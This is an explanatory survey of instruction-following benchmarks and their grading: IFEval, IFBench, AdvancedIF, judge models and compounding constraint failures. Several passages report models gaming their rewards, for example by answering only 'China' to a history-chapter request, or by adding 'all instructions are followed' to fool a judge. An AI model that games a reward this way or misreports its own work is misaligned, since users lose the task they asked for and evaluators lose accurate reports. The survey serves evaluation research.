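*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) criticises the prompts of both benchmarks as synthetic, mostly English and unlike the requests that deployed assistants receive. For IFBench, this criticism is fair of the constraints but not of most of the tasks, which real people wrote. The paper also describes a test of 1,000 prompts based on a company's own traffic. Its constraints tend to require JSON output with specified fields and permitted values. Office users are unlikely to need constraints such as writing every fifth word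 in French.

### Overfitting or harder constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning that they learn the particular examples in their training rather than the general skill. Both benchmarks use the same kind of task and method of grading, so the researchers attribute the gap to IFBench's unfamiliar constraints. They also point out that developers train on IFEval's types of constraint. The developers of Nemotron-4 340B, for example, made training data by combining synthetic instructions with IFEval's constraints.

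But the new constraints are also harder. The researchers deliberately included challenging ones, and many would be hard for people too. For example, few people could write a good answer using only words whose lengths are prime numbers.

Later results also suggest that difficulty matters. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put 54 of the 58 constraint types into new conversations and tested 14 models, which met 37.5% of the constraints on average. The models mostly struggled with the same ones. Constraints on sentences were among the three hardest groups for every model, and constraints on ratios were among the two easiest. One type requires a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve models failed it in all 369 attempts, and the other two, both Gemini models, passed in six of 62. If the scores mainly reflected what each developer trained on,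 they would probably vary more between models.

The same 14 models met 90.6% of the study's less mechanical requirements, such as keeping up a persona. IFEval doesn't include those either, so models can follow requirements that IFEval doesn't cover. The comparison is imperfect because judge models graded most of these requirements and ordinary chat training probably includes many similar requests.

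A better test would be to give both benchmarks to people, or to a model trained on neither. The closest available test is to train a model on some constraints and see whether it improves on others.

### Training a model on constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks a model's output and the model receives a reward if the output is right. A checker written for a benchmark can supply the reward. The researchers wrote 29 more types of constraint for training, called IFTrain, and used them together with IFEval's 25. The training works like this:

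1. Take a task from a public dataset and add up to five or six constraints, leaving out combinations that contradict each other.
2. Have the model write 16 responses.
3. Run the checkers on each response and calculate its reward.
4. Adjust the model so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.
5. Repeat with new prompts, typically for about 2,000 steps.

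For a prompt with n constraints, the reward is

R = v₁m₁w₁ + v₂m₂w₂ + … + vₙmₙwₙ.

Here vᵢ is the checker's result for constraint i, and mᵢ and wᵢ are a multiplier and a weight that the researchers set. If vᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and every multiplier and weight is 1, R is the number of constraints the response meets. If the 16 responses meet two constraints on average, training favours a response that meets three.

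The researchers report that this training raised the IFEval score of TÜLU-3-8B, a small open model, from 82.4 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 28.9 to 45.9. In their detailed results, which differ slightly, the training started from an earlier version, TÜLU-DPO, and the final IFBench score was 44.6.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TÜLU-DPO (starting model) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
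| TÜLU-3-8B (released version) | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| After RLVR on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| After RLVR with a quality reward added | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The gain on IFBench supports the overfitting explanation. Training on other constraints raised the score by 19 points while the test constraints stayed the same, so much of the original shortfall was probably due to lack of practice. However, the training and test constraints overlap slightly. Both include writing palindromes and making a keyword the m-th word of the n-th sentence.

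In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on one range of settings, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, and tested it on another, such as limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower than models whose training had covered the test range. This result is harder to explain by difficulty, since a person who can keep to 30 sentences can also keep to 10.

Both explanations are therefore probably partly right, though the evidence doesn't show how much of the gap each accounts for. A model will probably meet unusual requirements less often than its IFEval score suggests. But a low IFBench score is a poor predictor of how well it will meet ordinary requirements, because many of the benchmark's constraints are harder.

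### Constraints met at the task's expense

The training lowered the model's AlpacaEval 2 score, shown in the last column of the table, from 33.5 to 21.3. AlpacaEval 2 measures general answer quality by having a judge model compare a model's answers with those of a reference model. Scores on school mathematics and general knowledge fell only slightly.

The reward explains why. It depends only on the constraints, so a response can earn all of it without doing the task. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears more than once. Many models would write a proper recipe and repeat some words, but models trained with RLVR on constraints tend to put the constraint first. Here is an invented response that would pass:

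`Soak ladyfingers in coffee, spread mascarpone cream over them, dust with cocoa, chill overnight.`

The recipe repeats no word, but it gives no quantities and doesn't explain how to make the cream. Someone cooking from it would prefer a recipe that repeated words but included those details.

In one example from the study, a model was asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. The response had to have at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted text. The model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never addressed the pricing question.

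To measure the effect more generally, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate responses against the original prompts with the constraints removed. It rated the starting model's responses higher than the trained model's on both IFEval and IFBench prompts.

They then tried adding answer quality to the reward. A separate model gave each response a quality score S, and the final reward F depended on S and on V, the reward from the checkers:

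- F = V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7;
- F = V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or below;
- F = V if V is 0 or below.

This brought the AlpacaEval score most of the way back, to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30. Most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints had disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from the model neglecting the task. The result is from 1,100 steps of training, so longer training might have recovered some of the gain.

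In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) saw the same problem develop during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, and over 180 steps its IFBench score rose from 27% to 43%, while the median length of its answers to a set of validation prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18. One of those prompts asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model answered only "China" and received the full reward.

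The score fell only from 39.2% to 37.4% on AdvancedIF, a benchmark in which a judge model grades responses against human-written lists of yes-or-no criteria, so the very short answers may be mostly confined to prompts like those in training. When Goldstein and colleagues instead trained the model on document-writing tasks and gave most of the reward for content, its answers stayed above 380 words, but its IFBench score rose by less than one point.

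### IFBench scores since 2025

IFBench scores have risen a lot since its release. In November 2026, the highest score on *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, was 83.3%, for xAI's Grok 4.3. Another Grok model and MiniMax-M3 followed at 82.9%. The test has only 300 prompts, so each score has a margin of error of about four points and the three models are effectively tied.

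The rise shows that current models can meet most of these constraints, which looked hard in 2025. Some of the rise probably comes from models that reason before they answer. Xu and colleagues found that switching on reasoning raised Qwen3.5-27B's all-constraint rate on the same types of constraint from 22.3% to 37.6%.

It is less clear that models have become better at following unfamiliar requirements. All 58 types and their checkers have been public since 2025, so developers can now train on them as they did on IFEval's. The score doesn't show whether a model was trained this way. As with IFEval, a model can also pass without doing the task.

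One way to look for overfitting to IFBench is to use its constraints in a new setting, as Xu and colleagues did. The seven open models that they also ran on IFBench had all-constraint rates in the new conversations that were only 46% to 67% of their IFBench scores. These rates are hard to compare directly, because many of the new tasks have two or three constraints and most IFBench prompts have one. On per-constraint rates, which are a fairer comparison, the models kept 73% to 93% of their IFBench performance, and a different mix of constraint types could account for some of the remaining loss. None of the seven is among the current leaders, so the result is weak evidence of whether an 83% score would carry over.

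### Constraints that a model already meets

A model can do a task badly because its reward ignores the task. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, found that even easy constraints can also make models fail at tasks they would otherwise get right.

The researchers began with problems in mathematics, code and multi-hop question answering, in which a model must combine several facts. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved and turned features of each successful answer into five constraints, one each on method, length, style, keywords and structure. If an answer had 20 sentences, a constraint might require at least 18. The original answer already met the constraints, so the model could in principle have given it again.

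The result is the SustainScore:

SustainScore = problems solved both without and with the constraints ÷ problems solved without them.

A model that the constraints never disrupted would score 100%. None of the 21 models did. These are four of them:

| Model | Mathematics | Multi-hop questions | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 88.5% |
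| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86.5% | 58.4% | 51.2% | 65.4% |

IFEval scores don't predict these differences well. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met similar shares of IFEval's constraints (90.9% and 93.5%), but GPT-4.1 mini failed almost half of the coding problems it had previously solved, compared with about 7% for Claude.

In one problem that Claude failed, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has four fewer than Bo, and Rani has ten more than Monic. The constraints included writing at least 18 sentences and avoiding the word "metal". Claude correctly worked out that the three had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122. It then wrote a paragraph saying its calculations were accurate. A colleague would not expect a ban on the word "metal" to affect the addition, even if they found the ban odd.

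Some of the coding failures are easier to understand. One constraint required the word "close" in a function or variable name. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the required name of the main function to include it, so its solution failed even though the logic was correct. Renaming a variable would have been safe, but a hurried programmer could make the same mistake.

Performance drops quickly as constraints are added. Qi and colleagues tested eight models on mathematics problems, raising the number of required keywords from one to 16. Most of the drop in the success rate came within the first five keywords, and the rate then levelled off. Across the test, the models met over 94% of the keyword constraints on average but solved only about 84% of the problems.

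The SustainScore probably overstates how much of the loss the constraints cause. As a control, the researchers reworded mathematics problems to match the length of the constrained versions without adding constraints. They describe the effect as negligible, but the six models they tested still lost 5.4% of the problems on average, compared with 10.6% with constraints. About half of the loss in mathematics could therefore come from changing the prompt at all, and rewording prompts caused losses in IFEval++ too. The researchers don't report this control for code or multi-hop questions, where the losses are larger.

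### Instructions that go against training

How a model was trained can sometimes help predict where it will fail. People who write example answers for training usually follow the same conventions, such as setting out advice in bullet points, adding comments to code and answering questions correctly. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could depart from these conventions when told to. It used 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese, and judge models graded the answers.

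One prompt asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique and forbids numbered lists, bulleted lists and multiple paragraphs. Any competent colleague could put ten tips in one paragraph, so the reader expects the model to succeed. Someone who knows how often training examples present advice as a list would be less confident. That person has moved from what Dennett calls the intentional stance to the design stance.

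These are some of the English results. "Unusual layout" covers prompts like the one about physique.

| Model | All eight types | Unusual layout | Deliberately wrong answers | Code without comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 73.7% | 72.7% | 75.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 67.2% | 47.5% | 90.3% | 80.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 44.8% | 30.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 40.3% | 21.7% | 21.9% | 85.4% |
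| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.4% | 30.3% | 0.0% | 72.0% |

Knowing how a model was trained gives the better forecast of how it handles unusual layouts, at least for most of these models. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct failed more than three-quarters of the prompts that asked for such layouts. Among the 15 models the researchers compared, it ranked fifth on IFEval but last on Inverse IFEval. Only 41 English prompts are of this type, so small differences between models mean little.

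The same knowledge leads to the wrong forecast for code. All five models left out comments at least 72% of the time when told to, although one would expect them to struggle if developers train them to comment their code. Zhang and colleagues did not compare each instruction with its conventional opposite, so they can't show how many failures come from habit rather than the difficulty of the request. For example, one prompt requires getting exactly five of ten easy questions wrong, which takes some planning even without a habit of answering correctly.

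Models did worst on faulty questions, which contain no unusual instruction. In one example, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the question asks how many they make in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options are 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519. A reasonable person would point out that none is right. The researchers suspect that models often choose one anyway because training data rarely contains faulty questions. GPT-5 handled 60% of such questions well and Claude 4 Opus about 30%.

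Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their instructions are useful in themselves, and compare them to the puzzles in an IQ test. But some are ordinary requests, since plenty of people would like advice without bullet points. Reasoning before answering seems to help with prompts that ask for an unusual layout. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B-A22B passed 57.9% of them, and the non-thinking version passed 21.7%.

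## Graded difficulty and requirements a program cannot check

IFEval and IFBench leave out requests such as making an email warmer or explaining a contract to a beginner, because no short program can check the result. Even countable requirements can be hard for a program to check. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, give the example of a request for ten titles of no more than eight words each, where the program would first have to find the titles. Plenty of people set word limits, so Surge AI (2025), a company that writes prompts for AI developers, exaggerates when it claims almost no overlap between the instructions people give and those a program can verify.

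Benchmarks usually deal with such requirements by using a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that a judge model applies to each response.

### Three early benchmarks

InFoBench has 500 instructions, which experts split into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. One instruction, split into eight questions, asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. A program could check the customer numbers, but not whether the summary captures the main points. The score is the share of all questions answered "yes", so it is a per-constraint rate.

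Grading still takes judgement after a request is split into yes-or-no questions. Another instruction asks for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and one of the grading questions is whether the questionnaire is helpful. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *INFOBENCH* that people will struggle to agree on what that means. But when three experts graded the same responses, they agreed more on the yes-or-no questions than on overall scores from 1 to 5, especially for the harder instructions. The experts were slow and expensive, so the researchers used GPT-4 to grade the full benchmark. The six models they tested fell well short on the harder half of the instructions.

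Each level of FollowBench adds one constraint to the same starting instruction, up to five, and a judge model grades the result (Kutomanov, 2026, *Instruction Capacity*). Almost all of the 13 models tested did worse at level five than at level one. But the part that mixes constraint types has only 17 prompts per level, so one prompt moves its score by about six points. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) notes that models sometimes scored better at a higher level than at a lower one.

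ComplexBench, from 2024, looks at how the parts of an instruction fit together. It has four structures, shown here with invented examples.

| Structure | Example |
|---|---|
| Parallel | keep the reply short and mention the date |
| Chain | summarise the complaint, then write a reply based on the summary |
| Condition | if the customer wants a refund, apologise; otherwise, thank them |
| Nesting | if the customer wants a refund, summarise the complaint and then reply |

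The score accounts for which constraints depend on others, since a reply based on a wrong summary, for example, is of little use. Models did worse on instructions with chains, conditions or nesting than on those with parallel constraints. Harada and colleagues point out that the more complex instructions also contain more constraints, so the structure may not be the cause.

### How AdvancedIF works

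AdvancedIF, which researchers at Meta released in November 2025, applies rubrics to long conversations as well as single requests. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedIF*, describe 1,645 dialogues of three kinds:

| Where the instructions are | Dialogues | Average turns | Average criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one complex request | 402 | 1 | 7.4 |
| In earlier turns of the conversation | 736 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
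| In a system prompt | 507 | 11.2 | 9.8 |

Surge AI, which supplied the experts who wrote the dialogues, gives an example of the third kind. The system prompt sets up a fitness coach called Jack, who must be highly encouraging, use no exclamation marks and at most two emojis, and put the user's safety first. The user mentions a torn knee ligament, then asks for a plan to "look ripped" for a wedding in two months. A good answer has to be upbeat about the wedding while taking the knee injury into account.

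The experts wrote every prompt by hand. For the longer dialogues, they chatted with a model before writing a final message. The researchers kept only the prompts on which the model's final response broke an instruction, so the benchmark is harder than a random sample of similar conversations. They also avoided ambiguous requests and tests of factual knowledge.

The expert who wrote each prompt also wrote its rubric of up to 20 criteria, which other people reviewed. This should keep the rubric close to what the expert wanted from the request. OpenAI's o3-mini then uses the conversation and the rubric to judge whether the final response meets each criterion. The response gets credit only if it meets all of them, so the score is an all-constraint rate. Earlier responses aren't graded, so a model could ignore an instruction for several turns and lose no credit if it follows the instruction in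 the final response.

### One dialogue and its rubric

In one dialogue, a user asks for song suggestions over three turns. The rubric for the final response has four criteria:

| Criterion | Comes from | Could a program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Only family-friendly songs | turn 1 | no |
| 10 to 15 songs | turn 1 | yes, if it can find the titles |
| No songs from the Beatles | turn 2 | mostly, with a list of their songs |
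| No songs from earlier suggestions | turn 3 | mostly, by comparing titles |

Only one criterion comes from the last message. A model that answered that message alone could easily suggest 20 songs or include "Yellow Submarine".

Suppose instead that a model suggests 12 new songs, all suitable for children, and one is Nina Simone's cover of the Beatles' "Here Comes the Sun". A user who is tired of the band's tunes would reject it, while one who dislikes their voices might be delighted. The criterion doesn't specify whether covers count, so the judge has to choose. If it decides the cover breaks the rule, the response gets no credit despite meeting three of the four criteria.

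The all-or-nothing rule can also be stricter than a user would be. He and colleagues give an example from the data they used to train their own judge, in which a response recommends hikes in the Ozarks. An expert found that the response met six of seven criteria. It missed the seventh because it put trail names only in bold, when the criterion also required italics and underlining. The response would fail under AdvancedIF's rule, though many people would accept it or fix the formatting themselves.

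### Scores on AdvancedIF

These are results for four models, all with reasoning switched on:

| Model | One complex request | Earlier turns | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 73.9% | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 73.3% | 67.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 67.1% | 59.5% | 68.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9% | 61.8% | 53.8% | 63.8% |

The average gives each kind equal weight. Counting every dialogue equally would lower GPT-5's figure slightly, to 76.7%.

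These scores are much lower than models of the same generation get on IFEval. Llama 4 Maverick, which He and colleagues used for their training experiments, scored 89.9% on IFEval (averaged over strict and loose scoring) and 51.4% on AdvancedIF. But AdvancedIF also has more requirements per prompt and excludes prompts that the test model handled well, so the gap doesn't show that requirements needing judgement are that much harder to meet.

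The number of requirements alone makes a large difference to scores. If misses were independent, GPT-5 would need to meet about 98% of single criteria to score 86.9% on requests averaging 7.4 criteria. But the number of requirements doesn't fully explain the scores, because all four models did worse on dialogues with instructions in earlier turns, which have the fewest criteria, than on single complex requests.

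Scores have risen since, and in June 2026 the leaderboard site LLM Stats listed Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 at 85.0%. Surge AI now considers simple, explicit constraints like AdvancedIF's largely mastered, and has released a harder benchmark, ComplexConstraints. Its 75 prompts come from everyday work such as scheduling restaurant staff, and each has 15 to 40 criteria, many of which depend on one another. The top models scored under 40% at launch. Gemini 4 Hydrogen now leads Surge AI's *Benchmarks* page with 73.7%, although Surge AI doesn't specify whether the two figures use the same scoring.

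### A judge model against a program

A rubric score is only as good as the judge. One way to test a judge is to give it constraints that a program can also check. Harada and colleagues did this with ManyIFEval, their extension of IFEval to as many as ten constraints per prompt. GPT-4o and a program graded whether responses met every constraint:

| Constraints per prompt | Program | GPT-4o as judge | Difference |
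|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% | 24.1 points |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% | 44.4 points |

With ten constraints, the judge reported three times the true success rate. It also understated how much the success rate fell between five constraints and ten, which was 63% by the program's count but only 19% by the judge's.

These figures also give a minimum for the share of bad responses the judge passed. With five constraints, 42.6% of responses broke at least one. Even if the judge passed every good response, it must also have passed bad ones amounting to 24.1% of all responses, or 57% of the bad ones. With ten constraints the minimum is almost the same, at 56%, although a response then has more places to go wrong, which might have helped the judge catch a larger share. The judge's score was further off with ten constraints mainly because there were more bad responses to miss.

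GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers gave it no worked examples. Some of the difference may also come from the program, since IFEval's checkers fail some responses that a reader would accept. Evidence from newer judges suggests that they do worse on tone and style than on counting words and letters.

### Newer judges and human graders

Wen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ComplexBench, tested 22 judges against human graders. They collected 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models, and two people graded each response that a program couldn't grade. The judges received a checklist of constraints for each response and marked which ones it met.

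The table shows how well some of the judges did. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a judge's verdicts of one kind that are right with the share of the true cases it finds. The last column shows how well the judge ranked responses to the same instruction by quality, where 1 is a perfect match with the human order and 0 is no relation to it. The first row is for a group of people who had not graded the responses before.

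| Grader | Constraints met (F1) | Constraints broken (F1) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |

All the judges' high scores in the first column mean little, because the responses met 74.6% of the constraints and a judge that approved everything would score about 0.85. The second column is more informative, and the judges' scores vary widely there. Gemini 3 Pro comes fairly close to the human graders at spotting broken constraints but is further behind them at ranking. The newest of these models date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

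The judges were better at checking numbers and format than at checking style or whether a response suited a described situation. Disagreement among people can't fully explain this, because the gap between the judges and the human graders was also widest on style and situation. Judges also did worse when instructions had more constraints, when conversations ran to four turns or more, and when the responses came from stronger models. They are therefore least reliable for comparing the best models on long, realistic requests.

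A checklist helps a judge, just as yes-or-no questions helped the experts who graded InfoBench. Without one, DeepSeek-V3.2's ranking score fell from 0.395 to 0.288. The judges did especially badly without a checklist when the user's message contradicted the system prompt. The system prompt should take priority, but most of the judges preferred the response that obeyed the user, and so ranked the responses worse than chance.

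He and colleagues report that o3-mini, AdvancedIF's own judge, agreed with experts on 86.4% of single criteria. Its F1 score for broken criteria was only 0.633, so for every 100 failures it correctly identified, it missed or falsely reported about 116 others. Gemini 3 Pro did somewhat better, with 0.685.

A judge can lower an all-or-nothing score by failing criteria that a response met, or raise it by missing failures. If a judge wrongly failed 3% of met criteria and its errors were independent, it would reject 19% of perfect responses to prompts with seven criteria. GPT-5 passed 86.9% of the complex requests, so o3-mini probably doesn't make this mistake often. Most of the judge's mistakes are therefore likely to be missed failures, which would make AdvancedIF's scores somewhat too high. This inference is tentative because the experts checked the judge on a different set of responses.

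Models can also learn to exploit a judge. When He and colleagues used a judge's verdicts as a training reward, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge sometimes rewarded these remarks. Given a prompt for a birthday invitation in the voice of a friendly dragon, with only five exclamation marks, the model wrote the invitation, discussed its count of exclamation marks and then produced one revised copy after another. The researchers largely solved the problem by training a better judge and adding two criteria, one against self-evaluation and one against unfinished responses.

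Human graders are not a perfect standard either. In the study by Wen and colleagues, two trained graders initially agreed on 92% of constraints. Much of that is unsurprising, because most responses meet most constraints, and two people who said yes most of the time would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With graders agreeing 92% of the time, the reported kappa of 0.67 implies a chance agreement of about 76%, since (0.92 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.67. If disagreements were independent, two graders judging a response with five constraints would agree on all five only 66% of the time (0.92⁵). After discussion and a second check, agreement between the graders and the final verdicts rose to 95%, with a kappa of 0.87. Users don't hold such discussions before deciding whether they like a response, so A(x),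 the set of responses that a reasonable reader would accept, has no sharp boundary.

### What a rubric adds and what it costs

A rubric lets a benchmark include requests much closer to those people make, and test whether the response does the task in addition to checking requirements such as word count. But the score then depends on a judge that misses many failures, particularly on long lists of requirements and matters of style. IFEval's grader is mostly accurate, but its requirements are often unnatural.

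An AdvancedIF score also needs converting before it applies to a short request. Suppose the office worker asks for an email of three sentences that keeps the date and sounds warmer. At GPT-5's implied rate of about 98% per criterion, it would meet all three requirements about 94% of the time (0.98³), well above its AdvancedIF average of 77.9%. The true figure could be higher, because AdvancedIF uses prompts selected for difficulty, or lower, because its judge probably misses some failures.

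She should trust this estimate least for the email's warmth, since judges are less reliable on style than on numbers. Their mistakes can make her prediction less accurate, but she can still tell whether the email sounds warmer by reading it.

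## Up to twelve different requirements at once

AdvancedIF's longer lists of criteria are harder to satisfy in full, but its prompts also differ in subject, length and difficulty. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) introduces the Constraint Saturation Evaluation to isolate the effect of the number of constraints. The test varies that number from one to 12 and holds the rest as steady as possible. A program checks every constraint, because judge models miss many failures on long lists. The study made 369,753 checks across 15 models and 4,527 prompts.

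### How the test works

The test has 36 types of constraint. Some concern length, such as an exact number of words or paragraphs. Others ban a letter, require sentences in alphabetical order, or require the solution to a logic puzzle in JSON. For each prompt, a program draws some types at random, fills in their settings, shuffles the constraints and adds a topic. The settings come from the same ranges however many constraints there are, so word limits don't get stricter as constraints are added.

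Vasileva's sample prompt with four constraints asks for a short essay about renewable energy that must

- not contain the letter e;
- have exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each;
- use no word longer than eight characters;
- include the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

The writer has to do without "the", "energy" and "renewable". Here is an invented first paragraph that would pass:

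`Wind and sun can cut carbon. Solar roofs now do much of that work.`

The sample is harsher than most of the real prompts in one respect, because the test normally bans less common letters than e.

Many random combinations contradict themselves. For example, six sentences of at least ten words each can't fit into a response of exactly 50 words. The program looks for such conflicts and rejects about 32% of combinations of four constraints and 98% of combinations of 12. The longest lists therefore come from a narrower mix of constraints. Passing this screening doesn't prove that a response can meet every constraint. Xu and colleagues used a stronger filter for ComplexIF, keeping a task only if a strong model met every constraint in at least one of eight tries.

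### Results for 15 models

The average per-constraint rate fell steadily as constraints were added. For a prompt with k constraints, it was close to

72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹.

Each extra constraint lowered the rate to about 92% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted a formula for this decline to prompts with up to eight constraints. For eight constraints, it gives 72.0% × 0.922⁷, or 40.8%. The formula then predicted the rates for nine to twelve constraints with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

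The all-constraint rate fell much faster, from 70.7% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with 12. The last column below gives the smallest number of constraints at which a model met all of them in fewer than half of its responses.

| Model | Per-constraint rate with 1 | With 8 | With 12 | Falls below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
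| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% | 50.2% | 23.5% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 1 |

Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three constraints or fewer. But these constraints are hard even individually. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro met more than 90% of them when given one at a time, so most models started with little room before falling below half.

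### How failures compound

Much of the sharp drop follows from arithmetic. If a model has the same chance p of meeting each of k constraints, and its failures are independent, it meets all of them with probability pᵏ. This table shows how quickly pᵏ falls as k grows.

| Chance of meeting each constraint | All 3 | All 5 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
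| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

A model that meets 95% of constraints would fail four in ten requests with ten constraints. For a 95% chance of meeting all ten, it would need to meet each one with a probability of 0.95^(1/10), or about 99.5%, which means missing one constraint in 200 instead of one in 20.

The same formula gives the wrong answer when applied to the averages in Vasileva's results. With eight constraints, the average per-constraint rate is 40.8%, so the formula gives a 0.08% chance (0.408⁸) of meeting all eight. The models actually met all eight 5.7% of the time, about 70 times as often.

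The average doesn't show how much the models differ. Suppose half the models met every constraint and half met none. The average per-constraint rate would be 50%, and so would the all-constraint rate, although 0.5⁸ is only 0.4%. The real models differ less than this, but the effect is the same. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power before averaging gives 1.5%, most of it from GPT-5.5.

That is still well short of 5.7%, because constraints differ too. A prompt whose eight constraints are all easy has a good chance of a perfect response, and such prompts raise the all-constraint rate far more than one would expect from the average. Failures also sometimes occur together, which leaves more responses with none. The combined effect is visible in GPT-5.5's results alone. With six constraints it met 85.8% of them, and 0.858⁶ is 40%, but it met all six at least half the time.

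ComplexIF's results also show that raising the average per-constraint rate to the power of the number of constraints gives, at best, a rough estimate of how often models meet all of them. On average, its 14 models passed 33.4% of the tasks with one constraint, 20.5% of those with two and 12.5% of those with three, while the per-constraint rate stayed between 33% and 40%. Cubing even the highest of those per-constraint rates would give only about 6% for three constraints, roughly half the actual figure.

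### Which constraints fail first

Compliance generally fell most for constraints that a model has to keep track of while it writes. The table shows how often the 15 models met some constraints when each was given alone, and how often they met them across prompts with any number of constraints.

| Constraint | Alone | All prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of paragraphs, each of a minimum length | 100% | 40% |
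| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Last word of each sentence begins the next | 86% | 30% |
| Include certain words | 98% | 80% |
| No digits | 99% | 83% |
| Avoid a certain word | 98% | 90% |

A model can meet a requirement to include the word "carbon" by using it once, but each new sentence can put a response over a required sentence count. Vasileva also scored each response for partial success, so 48 words out of a required 50 earned 0.96. Where the average score was far above the pass rate, models were narrowly missing the requirement, and performance on these constraints tended to decline faster as others were added.

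The banned letter is an exception. Models met this constraint about as often when it was one of eight or more (45%) as when it was the only one (47%), even though it applies to every word and they often narrowly missed it. Excluding refusals and remarks about the rule itself, about 71% of first violations came in the first fifth of the response. If the difficulty were keeping track of the rule, more of them should come later.

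The ranking of broader groups is less certain, because it evidently depends on which constraints are in the test. Compliance with structural and ordering constraints fell twice as fast as compliance with constraints on particular words and letters. But in an earlier version of the study, with 30 constraint types, Vasileva found the fastest decline among relational constraints, such as putting items in order from a set of comparisons.

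### Planning, checking and trying again

A person with ten requirements to meet might plan first, check the draft against the list and start again if necessary. Vasileva tried a version of each step on three models.

Asking for a plan before the response made no consistent difference. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with a plan, falling below half at seven constraints instead of eight. The comparison prompt was just as long and had the same output limit, so the result isolates the effect of the instruction to plan.

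Asking a model to check and revise its response raised the all-constraint rate by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not change it for Claude Opus 4.7.

The third remedy was to generate five responses and count a success if any of them passed. If a model's chance on each try is p and the tries are independent, at least one of N tries succeeds with probability

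1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If attempts were independent, a model that passes 30% of the time would reach 83% with five tries, a gain of 53 points. The largest gains Vasileva observed were only 22 to 24 points, about two-fifths of that. The five responses were nearly always different texts, but they tended to fail on the same prompts. Dong and colleagues also found that failures cluster on certain requests. This is compatible with constraints being nearly independent of each other. A response with the wrong number of words may be about as likely as any other to contain a digit, even if the next attempt is likely to have the wrong number of words too.

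Raising the output limit made a larger difference than planning. With a higher limit and no plan, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below half at five constraints instead of three. Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit from 4,096 tokens to 16,384. The other models kept the lower limit in the main test, so the ranking partly reflects which models had room to reason.

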